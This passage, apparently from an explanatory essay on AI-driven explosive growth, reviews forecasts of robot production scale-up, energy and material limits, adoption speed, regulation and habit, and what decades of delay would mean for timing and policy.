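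For each requirement, Tadepalli estimates how many times AI's contribution doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up by itself only if both numbers are above 1. The estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, and both are very uncertain. Progress speeds up by itself in 49% of the simulations. The true odds may be lower because the calculation leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments and for training new models.

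All these forecasts concern work that people do at a computer. Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that perfect AI for all such work would raise output by about 19%, not counting the gain from workers moving to other tasks. Explosive growth would also require machines to do physical work.

### Producing robots in large numbers

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect physical work to be automated later than mental work, and more slowly at first, because companies have far less data on how people do physical tasks than mental ones, and because even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to produce in the millions. They guess that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms.

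Before robots are ready, AI could direct human workers through phones and sensors. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold:

- Better instructions could make workers about twice as productive.
- Better planning could make organizations about three times as productive.
- Office workers who moved into manual jobs could double the manual workforce.

A tenfold gain equals about nine years of growth at 30%. It would need no new hardware, so it could come early, but it would happen only once. The estimate is generous. It assumes that ordinary firms can match the best ones through planning, although the best ones may also have better equipment and locations. It also assumes that workers will accept an AI watching them all day. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note.

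Robot production is tiny compared with the human workforce. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing, so the trend is weak evidence about the growth of useful robots. Output of industrial robot arms, a mature product, was about 570,000 and doubling only every eight years.

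Denain and Rivière then suppose that at the end of 2027 robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, which today's robots are far from doing, and that money is no obstacle. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts would be high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, so the world's entire current annual supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids.

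They think humanoid robot production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and might plausibly reach 5 to 10 million. The Second World War offers a precedent. US output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the war effort and 2.8-fold a year once it began. Synthetic rubber is a less encouraging case, since building that industry from almost nothing took four years even with massive government funding.

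Ten million robots working nearly around the clock could work as many hours as about 40 million people, or roughly 1% of the world's workforce. Annual production would have to double about five more times to add the equivalent of 30% of the workforce in a single year. It would reach that level around 2035 if it doubled every year, or around 2045 if it doubled every three years, the recent average across all kinds of robots. Both dates depend on the leap in ability coming at the end of 2027, and each year of delay would push them back by a year.

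Production could speed up once robots build robots, a possibility Denain and Rivière leave out. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that robots able to reproduce themselves could double in about a year with current physical technology, provided AI did all the planning. Robots would also get cheaper to make as manufacturers gained experience. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate of the robot stock to double after every one to five doublings in its size.

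Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings. The total time then approaches six years, by which point physical limits would have stopped the acceleration. If the doubling time halves after every doubling, the total is two years, and if it halves after every five, the total is ten. Most of the delay would therefore come before robots could reproduce themselves without human help.

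Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar doubling time by a different method. Binder uses US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate how fast industry could expand if labor were free. Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

To double every year, an automated economy would have to get much more output from its capital than the US economy does today. At today's US ratio of output to capital, the capital stock would grow only 35% a year even if people invested all output. An automated economy might raise that ratio by running factories day and night and spending little on houses and offices.

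### Energy and materials

Davidson and Hadshar doubt that resources would stop a robot economy. Shortages have never capped GDP growth, because people used materials more efficiently, found substitutes or got better at mining. They think world energy use could rise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If energy use grew as fast as output, a thousandfold rise would take about 26 years at 30% annual growth and ten years if output doubled every year. Limits on energy could therefore end explosive growth within decades but would not prevent it from starting.

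The historical evidence is weaker than it seems, because past growth was slow enough for suppliers to keep up. Demand for copper that grows 3% a year doubles in 23 years. At 30% it would double in less than three, but new mines have often taken more than a decade to go from discovery to production. Robots could dig faster than people, but surveys, permits and negotiations with landowners would still take time.

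In an interview with Forethought, Binder argues that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier and that a fast-growing economy would want cheap, disposable infrastructure. If output doubles every year, a power plant that is ready a year sooner can contribute to twice as much later growth, so it would make sense to build whatever is quickest, even if it lasted only a few years. This would shorten the wait for energy but use more material.

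The AI boom has already provided a small test of how quickly supply can expand. Carollo and colleagues find that building data centers has driven up the prices of memory chips and other inputs enough to raise overall US inflation. Although data centers are a small part of the economy, their suppliers could not keep up with demand.

### How quickly firms adopt new machines

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, firms switch to a machine as soon as it becomes cheaper than a worker. Real firms take longer, and that delay has to be added to the dates in the simulations.

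Electricity is the standard example of slow adoption. Edison's first central power stations opened in 1882, but electric motors did not supply half of the mechanical power in US factories until about 1920. Manufacturers had laid out their factories around steam engines and gained little from motors until they changed the layout.

AI is spreading faster, although most firms still make little or no use of it. Carollo and colleagues found adoption growing rapidly among consumers and firms about three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT. They eventually expect large and lasting effects on productivity, and think most of the transition still lies ahead.

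AI may be adopted faster than electricity was. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but capable AI could plan its own introduction and train the staff. New companies could also build their business around AI from the start and take customers from firms that were slow to change. Such competition is weakest in public schools and hospitals, which provide many of the services that hold growth down.

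### Regulation and buyers' habits

Official procedures often run on fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give the example of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine. A key meeting on its emergency approval in the US took place almost a month after the company announced the trial results, possibly because the regulator had to give at least 15 days' public notice.

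If AI made research ten times as fast, a one-month wait for approval would delay as much progress as a ten-month wait does now, even though an economy growing 30% a year expands only about 2% in a month. Approvals would then take up a growing share of the time between an invention and its use, much as services with slow productivity growth take up a growing share of spending.

Licensing laws have no typical lifespan that could be used to forecast when they will end. According to Forethought, Binder's estimate of roughly annual doubling holds even under heavy regulation, and competition makes it hard for countries to choose to keep growth low. This is plausible for factories, which can move to wherever the rules are loosest, but less so for teaching and nursing, which mostly have to take place where the customers live. If a country allowed only humans to work as nurses, its patients would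 gain little from looser rules abroad.

Governments might also slow AI on purpose. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make AI systems safe. Their forecast for 2027 assumes no such pause or agreement.

The evidence suggests that buyers' habits could take anywhere from weeks to decades to change. People who talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days came to prefer AI for some conversations, while cinema took at least twelve years to take off after its invention. Habits could last much longer where a bad choice is frightening and hard to undo, as in childcare. If parents never changed their minds and only new generations of parents accepted machines, the change would take decades.

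### What a delay of decades would change

These delays can overlap, since manufacturers can build robot factories while legislatures debate licensing and buyers get used to machines. The timing therefore depends on the slowest step that growth can't do without. If that step took two or three decades, explosive growth would start between about 2046 and 2056, later than the most optimistic calculations for robots allow but earlier than in Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation.

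A delay of that length would matter a lot even if the constraint then disappeared. After twenty years, an economy growing at 3% a year is 1.8 times as large, compared with 190 times at 30%. Someone who is 60 today might not live to see the faster growth. Governments that counted on explosive growth to pay for pensions would have to borrow or raise taxes until it arrived. For an investor who could earn 5% a year elsewhere, a dollar of profit in 25 years is worth about 30 cents now.

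A delay could also be useful. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade, which they compare to living through the past century's technological change while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Leaders would have very little time to decide about new weapons, or about who controls the most powerful AI. Davidson and Hadshar add that if robots multiplied quickly, the country that led in AI and robotics could gain a decisive military advantage before others caught up.

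Dangerous technologies may arrive while the Baumol constraint is still holding back growth in total output. A small laboratory with excellent AI could design a new pathogen while nurses and builders were still working much as they do today. Governments that wait for GDP growth to accelerate before preparing could start too late.
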